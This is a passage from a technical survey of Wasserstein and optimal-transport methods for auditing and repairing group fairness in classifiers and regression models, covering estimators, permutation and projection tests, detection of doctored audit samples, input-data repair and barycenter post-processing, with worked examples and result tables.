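2. Set each row factor u(x) to a(x) / Σ_y K(x, y) v(y), which makes the rows add up to A's distribution.
3. Set each column factor v(y) to b(y) / Σ_x K(x, y) u(x), which makes the columns add up to B's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the factors settle. The plan is π(x, y) = u(x) K(x, y) v(y).

Each round takes about n² steps and consists of matrix-vector products, which suit graphics processors (*Greedy stochastic algorithms for entropy-regularized optimal transport problems*, 2018). Memory use also grows with n², but *Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method* (2018) avoids this by replacing K with a compressed approximation.

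Choosing ε is difficult. Suppose a lender accepts half of each group, and we code the decisions as 0 and 1. The true distance is zero. With ε = 1, the Sinkhorn plan still moves 27% of the mass between the two decisions, so the estimated distance is 0.27. With ε = 0.1, the estimate is 0.00005. A very small ε needs many more rounds, and entries of K can round to zero, which makes step 2 divide by zero unless the software works with logarithms. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects the bias by subtracting the average of the two samples' distances to themselves, which gives exactly zero here.

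Slicing reduces the problem to sorting. It projects both groups onto L random directions, sorts the projections to get a distance along each direction, and averages the L distances. In d dimensions this takes about L·n·d + L·n log n steps. Slicing can find differences that a column-by-column comparison misses. For the earlier pair of groups that differ only in how their two coordinates combine, projecting onto the diagonal gives a distance of 0.71. The auditor chooses L. The typical failure is that averaging shrinks a difference that shows up in only a few directions. If the groups differ along only one of 100 coordinates, a random direction picks up on average 8% of the difference. The max-sliced distance instead uses the direction with the largest distance, but the search can stop before finding it.

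The last method trains a critic, the network that stands in for f in the dual form of W1. It never builds an n² table, so the computation it needs depends mainly on the size of the network and the number of training steps. The Lipschitz constraint is hard to enforce. Engineers either clip the network's weights to a small range or add a penalty when the network's slope departs from 1. If the slope reaches 3, the estimate can be three times too large. If the network is too small or training stops early, the estimate is too low. Evaluating the critic on people it did not train on also matters, because a flexible network can memorize a sample. A later section covers using the same critic as a penalty while a model trains.

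### Why two samples from one group differ

Two samples from the same distribution almost never coincide, and a distance cannot be negative, so the differences do not cancel out on average. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected W1 between two such samples is about

0.31 · √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

The error is 0.044 for two samples of 100 people and 0.014 for two samples of 1,000. It shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), so an auditor needs four times as many people to halve it. The smaller group determines most of the error. Sampling 50 people from a minority and 5,000 from the majority gives 0.045, about the same as sampling 100 from each. Training code that computes distances on small batches has the same problem, and Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues note that the average loss is positive even between identical distributions.

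In d > 2 dimensions, the error shrinks only at a rate of about n^(−1/d), because a sample of a given size leaves larger gaps between points as d grows. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many people. Distances between distributions of hidden-layer vectors with hundreds of coordinates can't be estimated accurately from a realistic sample unless the vectors lie near a low-dimensional surface. Estimates of the sliced distance and the Sinkhorn divergence converge faster, but these quantities differ from the exact Wasserstein distance.

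A permutation test accounts for the positive bias by comparing the real groups with shuffled groups, which differ only by chance and whose distances have the same bias. The auditor computes the distance between the real groups, then shuffles the group labels and recomputes it, perhaps 999 times. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 distances, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one. For equality of opportunity, the auditor shuffles group labels only among people who would repay.

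A small sample can prove little, as the six applicants in the running example show. Their W1 is 0.2, and there are only 20 ways to split six scores into two groups of three. Eighteen of these splits give 0.2 and the other two give 0.33, so every split gives at least the observed distance and the p-value is 1. With 300 applicants in each group and the same proportions, shuffling the group labels would give a distance of about 0.016, so a distance of 0.2 would be very strong evidence that the two groups' score distributions differ.

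### Distance to the nearest fair distribution

A permutation test needs one number to compare, but a criterion such as equalized odds sets two conditions at once. *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (Si, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) measures how far the sample lies from the nearest distribution of people under which a given classifier would be fair. The transport cost of moving a person is the distance between their old and new inputs, and it is infinite if their group or true label changes, so only the inputs can move.

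Since only decisions matter, nobody has to move further than the classifier's decision boundary. Let d(x_i) be person i's distance to it, and p_i the share of that person's mass that crosses. The test solves

minimize (1/N) Σ p_i · d(x_i), with each p_i between 0 and 1, so that the gap between the groups closes

For a single criterion, sorting solves this in about N log N steps. The program ranks people by how much of the gap they close per unit of distance and moves them in that order until the gap is gone. In the running example, with the cut-off at 0.5, raising A's applicant at 0.4 by 0.1 is enough to make both acceptance rates 2/3. The test statistic is N times the minimum, or 0.1.

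Even if the classifier is fair, chance produces a gap of order 1/√N. Closing it means moving about √N people, each about 1/√N from the boundary, so the total distance moved stays roughly constant as the sample grows. Si and colleagues prove that this total follows a scaled chi-square distribution, that of a squared normal variable. The scale depends on the density of people near the boundary, which the auditor estimates with a smoothing width they choose. For a single criterion, this density affects the statistic and the threshold equally, so in large samples the test is close to an ordinary comparison of two averages.

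Si and colleagues trained a standard classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM) and a version with a fairness constraint on three datasets, covering heart arrhythmia, reoffending (COMPAS) and drug use. They repeated this on 1,000 random splits, holding out 30% of the data for evaluation, and counted how often each test, including Welch's test (a standard comparison of two averages), rejected fairness at the 5% level.

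| Classifier | Criterion and test | Arrhythmia | COMPAS | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Equality of opportunity, projection | 68.4% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Standard | Equality of opportunity, Welch | 76.1% | 100% | 35.5% |
| Standard | Equalized odds, projection | 75.1% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Constrained | Equality of opportunity, projection | 11.6% | 16.6% | 21.6% |
| Constrained | Equality of opportunity, Welch | 14.0% | 16.1% | 23.0% |
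| Constrained | Equalized odds, projection | 13.7% | 21.7% | 17.2% |

A perfectly fair classifier would fail the test about 5% of the time, so the constraint reduced the gap but did not remove it. The rates also depend on sample size, so a low rate on a small test set may only mean that the test could not detect the gap. The projection's main advantages over Welch's test are that it handles equalized odds and identifies which people near the boundary account for the gap.

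In another experiment, Si and colleagues shrank a classifier's coefficients by regularizing it increasingly strongly, and the test kept rejecting it. Shrinking pulls everyone's predicted probability toward 0.5, so a test on probabilities would detect less and less difference between the groups. But people above 0.5 stay above it, so the decisions hardly change.

With enough data, any test will reject a model over a trivial gap. Si and colleagues therefore offer a version that rejects only if the gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance. The result of either version applies only to the population that supplied the sample, so it may not hold when the model is used on a new population.

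### The same test for predicted numbers

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, adapt the idea to models that predict a number. Their cost allows the label to move as well:

c = α · ‖x − x′‖ + β · |y − y′|, and infinite if the group changes

The statistic T is the smallest average squared cost of reaching a distribution under which the model is fair, meaning that the groups have equal average predictions or equal average errors. For a linear model with coefficient vector ρ and the equal-average criterion, their formula simplifies to

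T = p_A · p_B · (difference in average prediction)² / ‖ρ‖²

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the sample. If the score in the running example is the only input, T is ¼ × 0.2² = 0.01. That is also the cost of moving both groups to their barycenter, since each applicant moves by 0.1.

N · T again follows a scaled chi-square distribution. In the general theorem, the scale depends on how much predictions vary around their average. Li and colleagues' simplified formula for linear models uses the squared predictions instead, which makes the scale too large unless the average prediction is zero. Adding 10 to everyone's prediction could therefore change the test's result, so users should subtract the average first.

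Li and colleagues compared the new test with a permutation test on simulated samples of 40 to 160 people. The new test took 2.66 seconds per experiment, compared with 35.92 for the permutation test, and rejected fair models less often. A permutation test rejects fair models at about the rate the auditor has chosen, so the new test rejects them less often than intended. This is consistent with its slightly lower power to detect unfairness in small samples.

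They also tested six models that predict final grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, in Portuguese secondary schools. For mathematics, no model showed a significant difference between girls and boys (p-values from 0.08 to 0.72). For Portuguese, all six did (p-values of 0.03 or less). Five predicted grades that were 0.25 to 0.38 points higher for girls on average. The sixth, a lasso regression, predicted grades that were 0.07 points lower for girls, and its p-value was still 0.01. A gap of 0.07 points on a 20-point scale hardly matters, which is a good reason to set a tolerance. The test also cannot show whether the girls really did better.

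The method also gives the smallest change in the inputs that would make a model fair. Li and colleagues applied this to house prices in Boston, with high- and low-pollution areas as the groups, and ranked the features by their contribution. The share of "lower status" residents came first by a wide margin. But for a linear model, their formula moves every area along the coefficient vector ρ, so each feature's contribution is proportional to its squared coefficient. The ranking would be the same for any other division into groups, so it does not show how the polluted areas differ from the others.

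### When the audited company picks the sample

All these tests assume that the sample was drawn honestly. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study the case where a company gives its auditor a sample doctored to have a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8. A supervisory authority with access to the full dataset then checks whether the sample is representative by comparing its distance to the full data with the distances of random samples of the same size. Like the shuffled labels, these random samples show how much distance arises by chance. The authority rejects the submitted sample if it is further from the full data than 95% of them.

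Lafargue and colleagues ran seven such tests, using KL divergence, Wasserstein distance, MMD and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two distribution functions). Some tests compared whole records, and others compared only the group and the decision. Each of the seven datasets had 5,000 or 20,000 records, and the samples contained 10% or 20% of them.

Alterations that invented records or rewrote entries changed the data little in Wasserstein distance, by only 0.05 to 0.13 for the full Adult income dataset. But they produced records absent from the original, which makes the KL divergence infinite, and the KL tests detected them consistently on three of the datasets. Alterations that used only real records, by favoring some over others or replacing some with copies of others, kept the KL divergence at 0.02 to 0.03 and were much harder to detect. For one of these on the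 Adult data, the KL and Wasserstein tests on whole records failed at both sample sizes, while the same tests on group and decision alone succeeded at one or both. Raising the ratio must change those two columns, and they have little sampling error because they have only four possible combinations.

Lafargue and colleagues then drew 100 samples at a time and looked for the highest ratio that passed all seven tests:

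| Dataset | True ratio | Highest ratio to pass, 10% sample | Highest ratio to pass, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | none above the true ratio |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In four datasets no sample came near 0.8. The income and travel data started close to it, so small changes were enough to reach 0.8. In the bank fraud data only about 1% of cases are positive, so a 10% sample contains about 20 positive cases, and honestly drawn samples would vary widely too.

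Larger samples make this harder, and Lafargue and colleagues recommend using them with a combination of tests. They also advise against letting the company choose the sample. An authority that holds the full dataset and the model's decisions can compute the true ratio directly, so it needs the distance tests mainly to show that the company's sample was not a fair draw.

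## Repairing the input data

When an audit finds that the input distributions differ between groups, the data producer can change the inputs until the distributions match, and leave the labels and later models alone. The oldest Wasserstein method for this repairs one numerical column at a time and needs little more than sorting.

### Replacing values rank by rank

Feldman and colleagues keep each person's rank within their group and replace the value at that rank. Someone in group s with value x receives

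x̃ = Q_M(F_s(x))

where F_s(x) is the share of the group at or below x, and Q_M is the quantile function of a middle distribution M. At every rank, M takes the median of the groups' values, which makes its total W1 distance to the groups as small as possible. With two groups any value between the two is a median, and the midpoint gives the equally weighted W2 barycenter. With three groups the median and the barycenter can differ. If the values at some rank are 400, 500 and 900, the median is 500 and the barycenter has 600.

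Real groups differ in size, so the procedure works with buckets of people:

1. Count the members of the smallest group. This is the number of buckets.
2. Sort each group's values and divide them evenly into that many buckets.
3. Represent each bucket by its median.
4. For the lowest bucket, take the median of the groups' representatives. Do the same for the next bucket, and so on up.
5. Give everyone in a bucket the value from step 4.

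If the groups have 190 and 810 members, about four people in the larger group end up sharing each value, so some detail disappears even where the groups did not differ.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the repair with invented test scores. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman z standard deviations above her group's mean scores 550 + 100z, and a man z above his scores 400 + 50z. The repair gives both the midpoint, 475 + 75z, so each group ends up with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. For example, a woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, and both receive 625.

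The repair also gives different scores to people who started with the same one. A woman with 550 is average for her group and receives 475, while a man with 550 is three standard deviations above the men's average and receives 700. Whether that is fair depends on whether the gap between the groups came from the test itself or from a real difference in what the test measures.

New applicants' scores need the same repair as the training data. Suppose a college learns from repaired scores to admit applicants who score above 625, which 2.3% of each group do. If it applies this cut-off to raw scores, it admits 23% of the women and almost none of the men.

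The groups used for ranking do not have to be the protected ones. Feldman and colleagues point to a Texas law under which the state university admits the top tenth of every high school class. Because a student's school correlates with race, ranking students within each school works much like a repair.

### Three datasets

Feldman and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The smallest comes from the US Supreme Court case Ricci v. DeStefano and holds the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters, grouped as white and non-white. The German credit data describe 1,000 borrowers, split at age 25. The Adult data describe 48,842 people, split by sex, and the label is whether each person earns more than $50,000. The method only works on values that can be ranked, so Feldman and colleagues dropped all unordered categories.

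Feldman and colleagues measured utility as one minus the balanced error in predicting the label. The repair raised the disparate impact ratio from below 0.8 to above 0.8 on all three datasets. On Adult, full repair lowered the utility of a support vector machine from about 74% to 72%. On German credit, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. They suspect that the difference comes from the labels of the two datasets.

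The Ricci data have no independent label, so Feldman and colleagues treated the pass rule actually used, a combined score of at least 70%, as the true label. Utility therefore starts at 100%, and any repair that changes who passes lowers it, whether or not the candidates who now pass would make better lieutenants.

They also repaired Adult for sex and race together, treating each combination as a group. This reduced utility by about as much as the larger of the two losses from repairing for sex or race alone, probably because the dataset is large enough to leave many people in each combination. On Adult and German credit, they could match the fairness of three earlier methods with higher accuracy. Some of that advantage may come from weighting the two labels equally in training, since their logistic regression beat the earlier baseline even before repair.

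### Several features at once

Repairing one column at a time leaves the relations between columns within each group as they were. If hours worked rise with age among men but not among women, that remains true after the repair, because everyone keeps their rank within their group in each column. In the earlier example with group A at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and group B at (0, 1) and (1, 0), each column already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing and the records still reveal everyone's group.

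del Barrio and colleagues transport whole records instead. They compute the best plan π between the groups and, for every pair it matches, place a point at w_A·x + w_B·y with mass π(x, y), where w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of the population. These points form the barycenter. In the example one best plan matches (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (1, 1) with (1, 0), and both groups move to (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).

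When the groups differ in size, the plan matches some people with several partners. Suppose group A has applicants at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and group B has applicants at 0.4 and 0.8. If the groups have equal weight, the plan splits A's applicant at 0.4 equally between B's two applicants, so that person has two positions in the barycenter, 0.4 and 0.6. The producer can handle this in two ways.

Averaging each person's destinations gives them one new value. A's scores become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and B's become 0.33 and 0.67. The groups no longer have any scores in common, and accepting scores of 0.5 or above accepts two thirds of A and half of B.

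Splitting replaces a person's record with several weighted ones, one for each destination. Both groups then have the same scores with the same weights: a third at 0.3, a sixth at 0.4, a sixth at 0.6 and a third at 0.7. Parity holds exactly, but A's middle applicant now has one record on each side of the cut-off. A lender that has to give one answer must pick one of the records at random.

del Barrio and colleagues compared these options on 29,825 Adult records with five numerical features. They trained two models on 27,325 unrepaired records and repaired only the 2,500 test records.

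| Model | Repair | Error | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 20.6% | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | One column at a time | 21.3% | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | Whole records, averaging | 21.8% | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | Whole records, splitting | 20.8% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | None | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Random forest | One column at a time | 21.5% | 1.09 |
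| Random forest | Whole records, averaging | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Random forest | Whole records, splitting | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Splitting had the lowest error of the three repairs for both models. Its ratio is 1 by construction because it gives the two groups identical test records. The 95% confidence intervals for the other repairs all include 1, so 2,500 records are too few to show that repairing column by column is less fair here. The forest lost much more accuracy than the logistic regression. It learned its rules from the original values, and the repaired records may fall on the wrong side of its many cut-offs.

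### A bound on the lost accuracy

del Barrio and colleagues justify the barycenter by limiting how much accuracy a repair can cost. Let η(x) be the probability that someone with inputs x repays, and assume for now that it is the same function in both groups. The argument has four steps.

1. Before the repair, the best rule lends when η(x) is above 1/2. Apply the same rule to the repaired value x̃.
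2. The two decisions differ only if 1/2 lies between η(x) and η(x̃). The extra chance of a mistake is then |2η(x) − 1|, which is at most 2·|η(x) − η(x̃)|.
3. If η changes by at most K per unit of distance, this is at most 2K times the distance the person moves.
4. The average distance is at most the root of the average squared distance. For transport to a common distribution ν, the average squared distance is w_A·W2(A, ν)² + w_B·W2(B, ν)². The barycenter makes this as small as possible, and the minimum is w_A·w_B·W2(A, B)².

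Therefore

extra error ≤ 2K · √(w_A · w_B) · W2(A, B)

In the running example, the bound is 2K × ½ × 0.2 = 0.2K. If the probability of repayment rises one for one with the score, the repair can add at most 20 percentage points of error, which is a weak guarantee. Because this is only an upper limit, another target distribution could still add less error in practice.

The theorem in the 2018 preprint has the square root, with the larger constant 2√2, but the last line of the discussion gives √2 · K · w_A · w_B · W2(A, B)². That cannot be right, because an error rate has no units and this expression changes by a factor of 1,000 when income is in dollars instead of thousands of dollars.

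A more serious problem is that the theorem allows η to differ between the groups. In the proof, the rule applied to the repaired data then still depends on each person's group. Suppose X is independent of S, and everyone in B repays while nobody in A does. The groups' inputs already match, so the repair changes nothing and the bound is zero. But a model that uses S can make no mistakes, while the best model that uses only the repaired inputs misclassifies everyone in the smaller group.

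The bound needs an additional term to cover this case. Write η_A and η_B for the two groups' repayment probabilities, and let the rule for repaired data use their average, weighted by w_A and w_B. The extra error is then at most

2K · √(w_A · w_B) · W2(A, B) + 4 · w_A · w_B · (average of |η_A(x̃) − η_B(x̃)|)

The new term is large when labels differ by group among people with the same repaired inputs. If that difference comes from biased records, losing the ability to predict it may be welcome.

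### Why partial repair can fail

Because full repair can be expensive, Feldman and colleagues also offer partial versions, with a parameter λ that runs from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair). Their geometric repair moves each value part of the way:

x → (1 − λ)·x + λ·x̃

Geometric repair keeps everyone's rank within their group and moves each group's distribution a fraction λ of its W1 distance to the common target distribution. A combinatorial version moves values only to other values that occur in the data, and can reverse the order of two people in the same group. The two performed similarly in the experiments. At some settings the classifier accepted a larger share of the minority than of the majority, so more repair does not always bring the ratio of their acceptance rates closer to 1.

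Geometric repair reduces W1 steadily, but TV may not fall with it. In the running example, moving both groups halfway to the barycenter gives group A scores of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65, and group B scores of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. W1 falls to 0.1 but TV rises from 1/3 to 1, as happened when B moved halfway toward A.

One might blame this on having only six applicants, but del Barrio and colleagues give an example with smooth distributions. One group is spread evenly between 2 and 3, and the other between −3 and −2. The barycenter is spread evenly between −½ and ½. For a partial repair λ,

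TV = min(1, 5·(1 − λ))

At λ = 0.8 the groups occupy the intervals from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 0. Up to that point they do not overlap, so a cut-off at 0 accepts all of one group and none of the other. The largest possible parity gap therefore stays at 1 until λ exceeds 0.8.

Geometric repair works better when the groups' distributions overlap smoothly. For two normal distributions with the same spread whose means are one standard deviation apart, a halfway repair lowers the total variation distance from 0.38 to 0.20. Geometric repair is therefore reasonable when the groups' histograms largely coincide, and risky when they are far apart or consist of a few distinct values.

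### Random repair

del Barrio and colleagues avoid the problem by repairing some people completely and leaving the others alone. For each person, a coin that lands heads with probability λ decides whether to use x̃ or keep x. A share λ of each group then follows the common distribution, so the groups can differ only in the rest:

TV after random repair = (1 − λ) · TV before ≤ 1 − λ

In the running example, λ = ½ gives a TV of 1/6, where the geometric repair gave 1. W1 is 0.1 under both.

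Random repair also has drawbacks. It moves half the people the full distance, so the average squared movement is 0.005, twice that of the geometric repair. It can give different scores to two applicants in the same group with identical records, depending on the coin flip.

Under random repair, a fixed model's error is (1 − λ) times its error on the original records plus λ times its error on the fully repaired ones. On the Adult dataset, del Barrio and colleagues looked for the smallest λ at which the confidence interval for the disparate impact ratio reached 0.8, averaging results over 100 runs of random repair.

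| Model | Repair | λ needed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.3 | 20.7% |
| Logistic regression | Geometric | 0.55 | 21.4% |
| Random forest | Random | 0.5 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | Geometric | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The mixture formula predicts 20.7% for the logistic regression, which matches the reported value. For the forest it predicts 18.6%, less than the reported 19.3%, so the experiment did not follow the theory exactly. Random repair still had the lower error in both cases, but for the forest, geometric repair achieved the higher ratio at larger values of λ.

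### Reweighting records instead of moving them

Changing values in the data can produce records that match no real person. Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *FairWASP* by reweighting records instead of changing them. Among the weights that make the favorable label equally common in every group, they choose those that keep the dataset closest to the original in Wasserstein distance. They prove that whole-number weights are optimal, so the reweighting can be done by deleting some records and copying others, and any learning algorithm can use the resulting dataset.

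The guarantee covers the training labels and is much weaker than matching the groups' inputs. Suppose again that only applicants with scores of 0.6 or more repay, one in A and two in B. Deleting A's applicant at 0.4 and copying the one at 0.6 makes the repayment rate two thirds in both groups. But new applicants are not reweighted, so a model that learns to lend at 0.6 and above still accepts a third of A and two thirds of B. TV between the groups' training scores also rises, from 1/3 to 2/3.

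### Records that arrive later

A transport plan covers only the people in the sample. The producer could add each new applicant's record and solve the whole problem again, but this soon becomes slow.

Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, learn a plan from a small labeled sample and apply it to a large archive. They want the inputs to be independent of S among people with the same value of an accepted attribute, such as college education. This leaves differences in education between the groups alone, on the view that they are a matter for society and that the repair should deal with the rest. Within each education level they treat each feature separately:

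1. Lay an even grid over the range of the feature in the sample.
2. Estimate each group's distribution on the grid by smoothing its data.
3. Compute the barycenter and a transport plan from each group to it.
4. For a new record, pick the grid point just below or just above at random, with the nearer one more likely. Then draw a destination from that point's row of the plan.

The computation needed to find the plan depends on the size of the grid, not the length of the archive. A random draw replaces splitting records, so each person still has only one.

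On Adult, with sex as S, Langbridge and colleagues learned the plan from 10,000 records and repaired 35,222 others. They measured unfairness as the KL divergence between the groups, averaged over both directions. It fell from 0.55 to 0.31 for age and from 1.31 to 0.37 for hours worked. In a simulation with 500 records for learning and 5,000 to repair, it fell from about 6.3 to 0.4.

These figures are useful mainly for comparison. The simulated groups are normal distributions one standard deviation apart, for which the exact divergence is 0.5, so the estimates before repair are more than ten times too high. The method also assumes that the archive resembles the sample and that each record includes the person's group. If S is missing and the producer guesses it wrong, they will apply the wrong map. In the running example, A's applicant at 0.4 would receive 0.3 instead of 0.5.

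Small subgroups make the estimates in step 2 unreliable. In *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) therefore keep collecting records from each subgroup until one more record hardly changes that subgroup's estimated distribution. In simulations, the repair then worked equally well when one of the two levels of the accepted attribute made up only 2.5% of the population. This method helps only if the producer can find more people from the rare subgroup.

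They compared this method with geometric repair on the Adult dataset. Each figure is the unfairness after repair divided by the unfairness before it, so a value above 1 means the repair increased unfairness.

| Feature | Geometric, sample | Stopping rule, sample | Stopping rule, new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| Capital gain | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Capital loss | 3.11 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

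Geometric repair tripled the difference between men and women in capital loss. The earlier paper had left out both capital features because the two groups barely differed on them, so there was little to repair and a small disturbance could cause a large relative increase. A producer would do better to test each column first and repair only those on which the groups differ.

De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, extend the transport map to new points. In one dimension, the best map never reverses the order of two records. In several dimensions, the corresponding property is cyclical monotonicity: no exchange of destinations among records would lower the total squared distance. To preserve this property, their method gives each known destination x̃_j a number ψ_j and sends a new record x to the destination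 with the largest value of ⟨x, x̃_j⟩ − ψ_j, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. This divides the space into regions whose records all share one destination, and a further step smooths the jumps between regions.

The smoothing can be very slight. In the running example, where A's scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 move to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, their formula moves every new score of 0.303 or less to 0.3, and every score from 0.305 to 0.505 to 0.5. Two applicants who score 0.30 and 0.31 therefore end up 0.2 apart. With hundreds of known records, the destinations are closer together and the jumps are smaller, and De-Diego and colleagues recommend skipping the smoothing for large samples.

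The clearest gain is speed. With 200 known people and 40 new ones in each group, repairing the new records took 0.17 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for solving the problem again. In simulated data with five features, repairing one feature raised the disparate impact ratio of a logistic regression from 0.45 to 0.76 but lowered its accuracy from 82% to 75%.

On German credit, De-Diego and colleagues repaired only the amount of the loan, with age as the sensitive attribute, and tested three models by tenfold cross-validation:

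| Model | Ratio, no repair | Ratio, unsmoothed | Ratio, smoothed | Accuracy, no repair | Accuracy, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Decision tree | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 71.6% | 72.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 75.7% | 73.7% |

Only gradient boosting improved clearly, and the decision tree became less fair. Most of the ratios varied by about 0.1 between folds because each test fold contains only about 19 young borrowers. The other columns can still reveal age.

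The same data cast some doubt on Feldman and colleagues' explanation for the collapse to 50%. Of the 190 young borrowers, 110 are good risks, as are 590 of the 810 older ones. Guessing the label from the age group alone gives a utility of about 55%, so age carries little information about credit. The fall from 72% to 50% therefore suggests that repairing every column removed much information besides age.

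## Repairing the predictions of a finished model

Repairing the inputs can remove information unrelated to the group, as seems to happen with the German credit data. A lender can instead leave the data and the model alone and change only the model's scores. That leaves one number per person to repair, and a theorem identifies the most accurate way to do it.

### The barycenter theorem

Suppose a model predicts a number, such as a salary. Let f(x, s) be the average outcome among people in group s with inputs x. No other predictor has a smaller average squared error, but f usually has a different distribution in each group. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* and, independently, Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, derive the predictor with the least squared error among all those that satisfy demographic parity:

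g(x, s) = Σ_t w_t · Q_t(F_s(f(x, s)))

Here F_s and Q_t are the distribution and quantile functions of the groups' predictions, and w_t is group t's share of the population. The formula averages the predictions at the person's rank in every group. Every group's predictions then follow the barycenter ν, and the squared error rises by

extra error = Σ_s w_s · W2(μ_s, ν)²

where μ_s is the distribution of f in group s. The proof has four steps.

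1. The outcome is f(x, s) plus noise that averages zero for every x and s. The noise adds the same amount to every predictor's squared error, so the extra error of g is the average of (f − g)².
2. Within group s, pairing each person's f with their g gives a transport plan from μ_s to the distribution of g. The average of (f − g)² in that group is therefore at least the squared W2 distance between the two distributions.
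3. Parity means that g has the same distribution in every group. The extra error is therefore at least the weighted sum of squared distances to one common distribution, and the barycenter makes that sum as small as possible.
4. On a line, the best plan keeps everyone's rank. If each μ_s has a density, so that ties have probability zero, this plan is a map. The formula for g applies that map, so it attains the minimum.

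For two groups, the extra error simplifies to w_A · w_B · W2(A, B)². In the running example, moving each score by 0.1 adds an error of ¼ × 0.2² = 0.01. Predicting 0.5 for everyone would also satisfy parity but add 0.037.

Suppose a model predicts salaries for two groups of workers. Group A has a quarter of the workers and a median predicted salary of 30,000, and group B has the rest and a median of 40,000. After the repair, both medians are 0.25 × 30,000 + 0.75 × 40,000 = 37,500, so the median worker in A gains 7,500 and the median worker in B loses 2,500. The total payroll does not change, because the barycenter has the same average as the original predictions. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* counts the 5,000 difference between the gain and the loss as extra money the employer has to pay, but B has three workers for every one in A, and 7,500 − 3 × 2,500 = 0.

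The theorem measures error against recorded outcomes. If past salaries undervalued people in A, some of the extra error only measures how far the repaired predictions are from biased records.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

In practice nobody knows f or the groups' exact distributions. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* replaces f with any trained model and estimates the distributions from unlabeled people, whose outcomes can remain unknown:

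1. Take a sample of unlabeled people from each group and split it into two halves.
2. Compute the model's prediction for each of them and add a tiny random number, for instance between −0.00001 and 0.00001.
3. Sort the predictions in each half.
4. For a new person, compute the prediction, add a tiny random number, and find its position in the first half of their own group. This gives a rank, such as 60% of the way up.
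5. Look up the prediction at that rank in the second half of every group, and average these predictions using the groups' shares as weights.

The sorting happens only once, and each new person then needs just a quick search through a sorted list.

The random numbers in steps 2 and 4 break ties. Without ties, a new group member's prediction is equally likely to fall in any of the gaps between that group's sorted predictions, whatever the model and the population. Ranks are therefore almost evenly spread in every group, and people with equal ranks receive equal repaired predictions.

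This leads to a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions. If the smaller group has N unlabeled people, the largest gap in acceptance rates at any cut-off is, on average over samples,

at most 6 / √(N + 1)

The bound is about 0.1 when the smaller group has 3,600 people and 0.6 when it has 100, which is too large to guarantee much. The bound is cautious, though, since a large-sample approximation for two groups of N people each gives an average gap of about 1.7/√N, or 0.03 for 3,600 people.

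The guarantee holds however accurate the model is, but only if the unlabeled people come from the population the lender will score. The accuracy of the repaired predictions does depend on the model. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) shows that, in a range of settings, repairing the ordinary regression method with the smallest worst-case error gives the fair method with the smallest worst-case error. It concludes that practitioners can focus on improving the ordinary model and repair its predictions afterward.

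### Experiments

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* tests the algorithm on five datasets. The models predict violent crime rates in US communities, grade averages in law school and in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, final grades in Portuguese schools, and first-semester grades at an unnamed university. The groups are defined by race in the first three datasets and by gender in the other two. Each entry below gives the squared error, then the largest difference between the groups' shares of predictions below any cut-off (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance), both averaged over 30 random splits.

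| Data | Linear model | Linear, repaired | Random forest | Forest, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.033, gap 0.55 | 0.041, gap 0.12 | 0.020, gap 0.45 | 0.033, gap 0.08 |
| Law school | 0.107, gap 0.15 | 0.141, gap 0.02 | 0.046, gap 0.11 | 0.064, gap 0.02 |
| Youth survey | 0.153, gap 0.73 | 0.203, gap 0.09 | 0.055, gap 0.55 | 0.070, gap 0.03 |
| Portuguese schools | 4.77, gap 0.50 | 5.62, gap 0.04 | 3.59, gap 0.45 | 4.18, gap 0.02 |
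| University | 2.24, gap 0.14 | 2.98, gap 0.02 | 1.31, gap 0.10 | 1.49, gap 0.01 |

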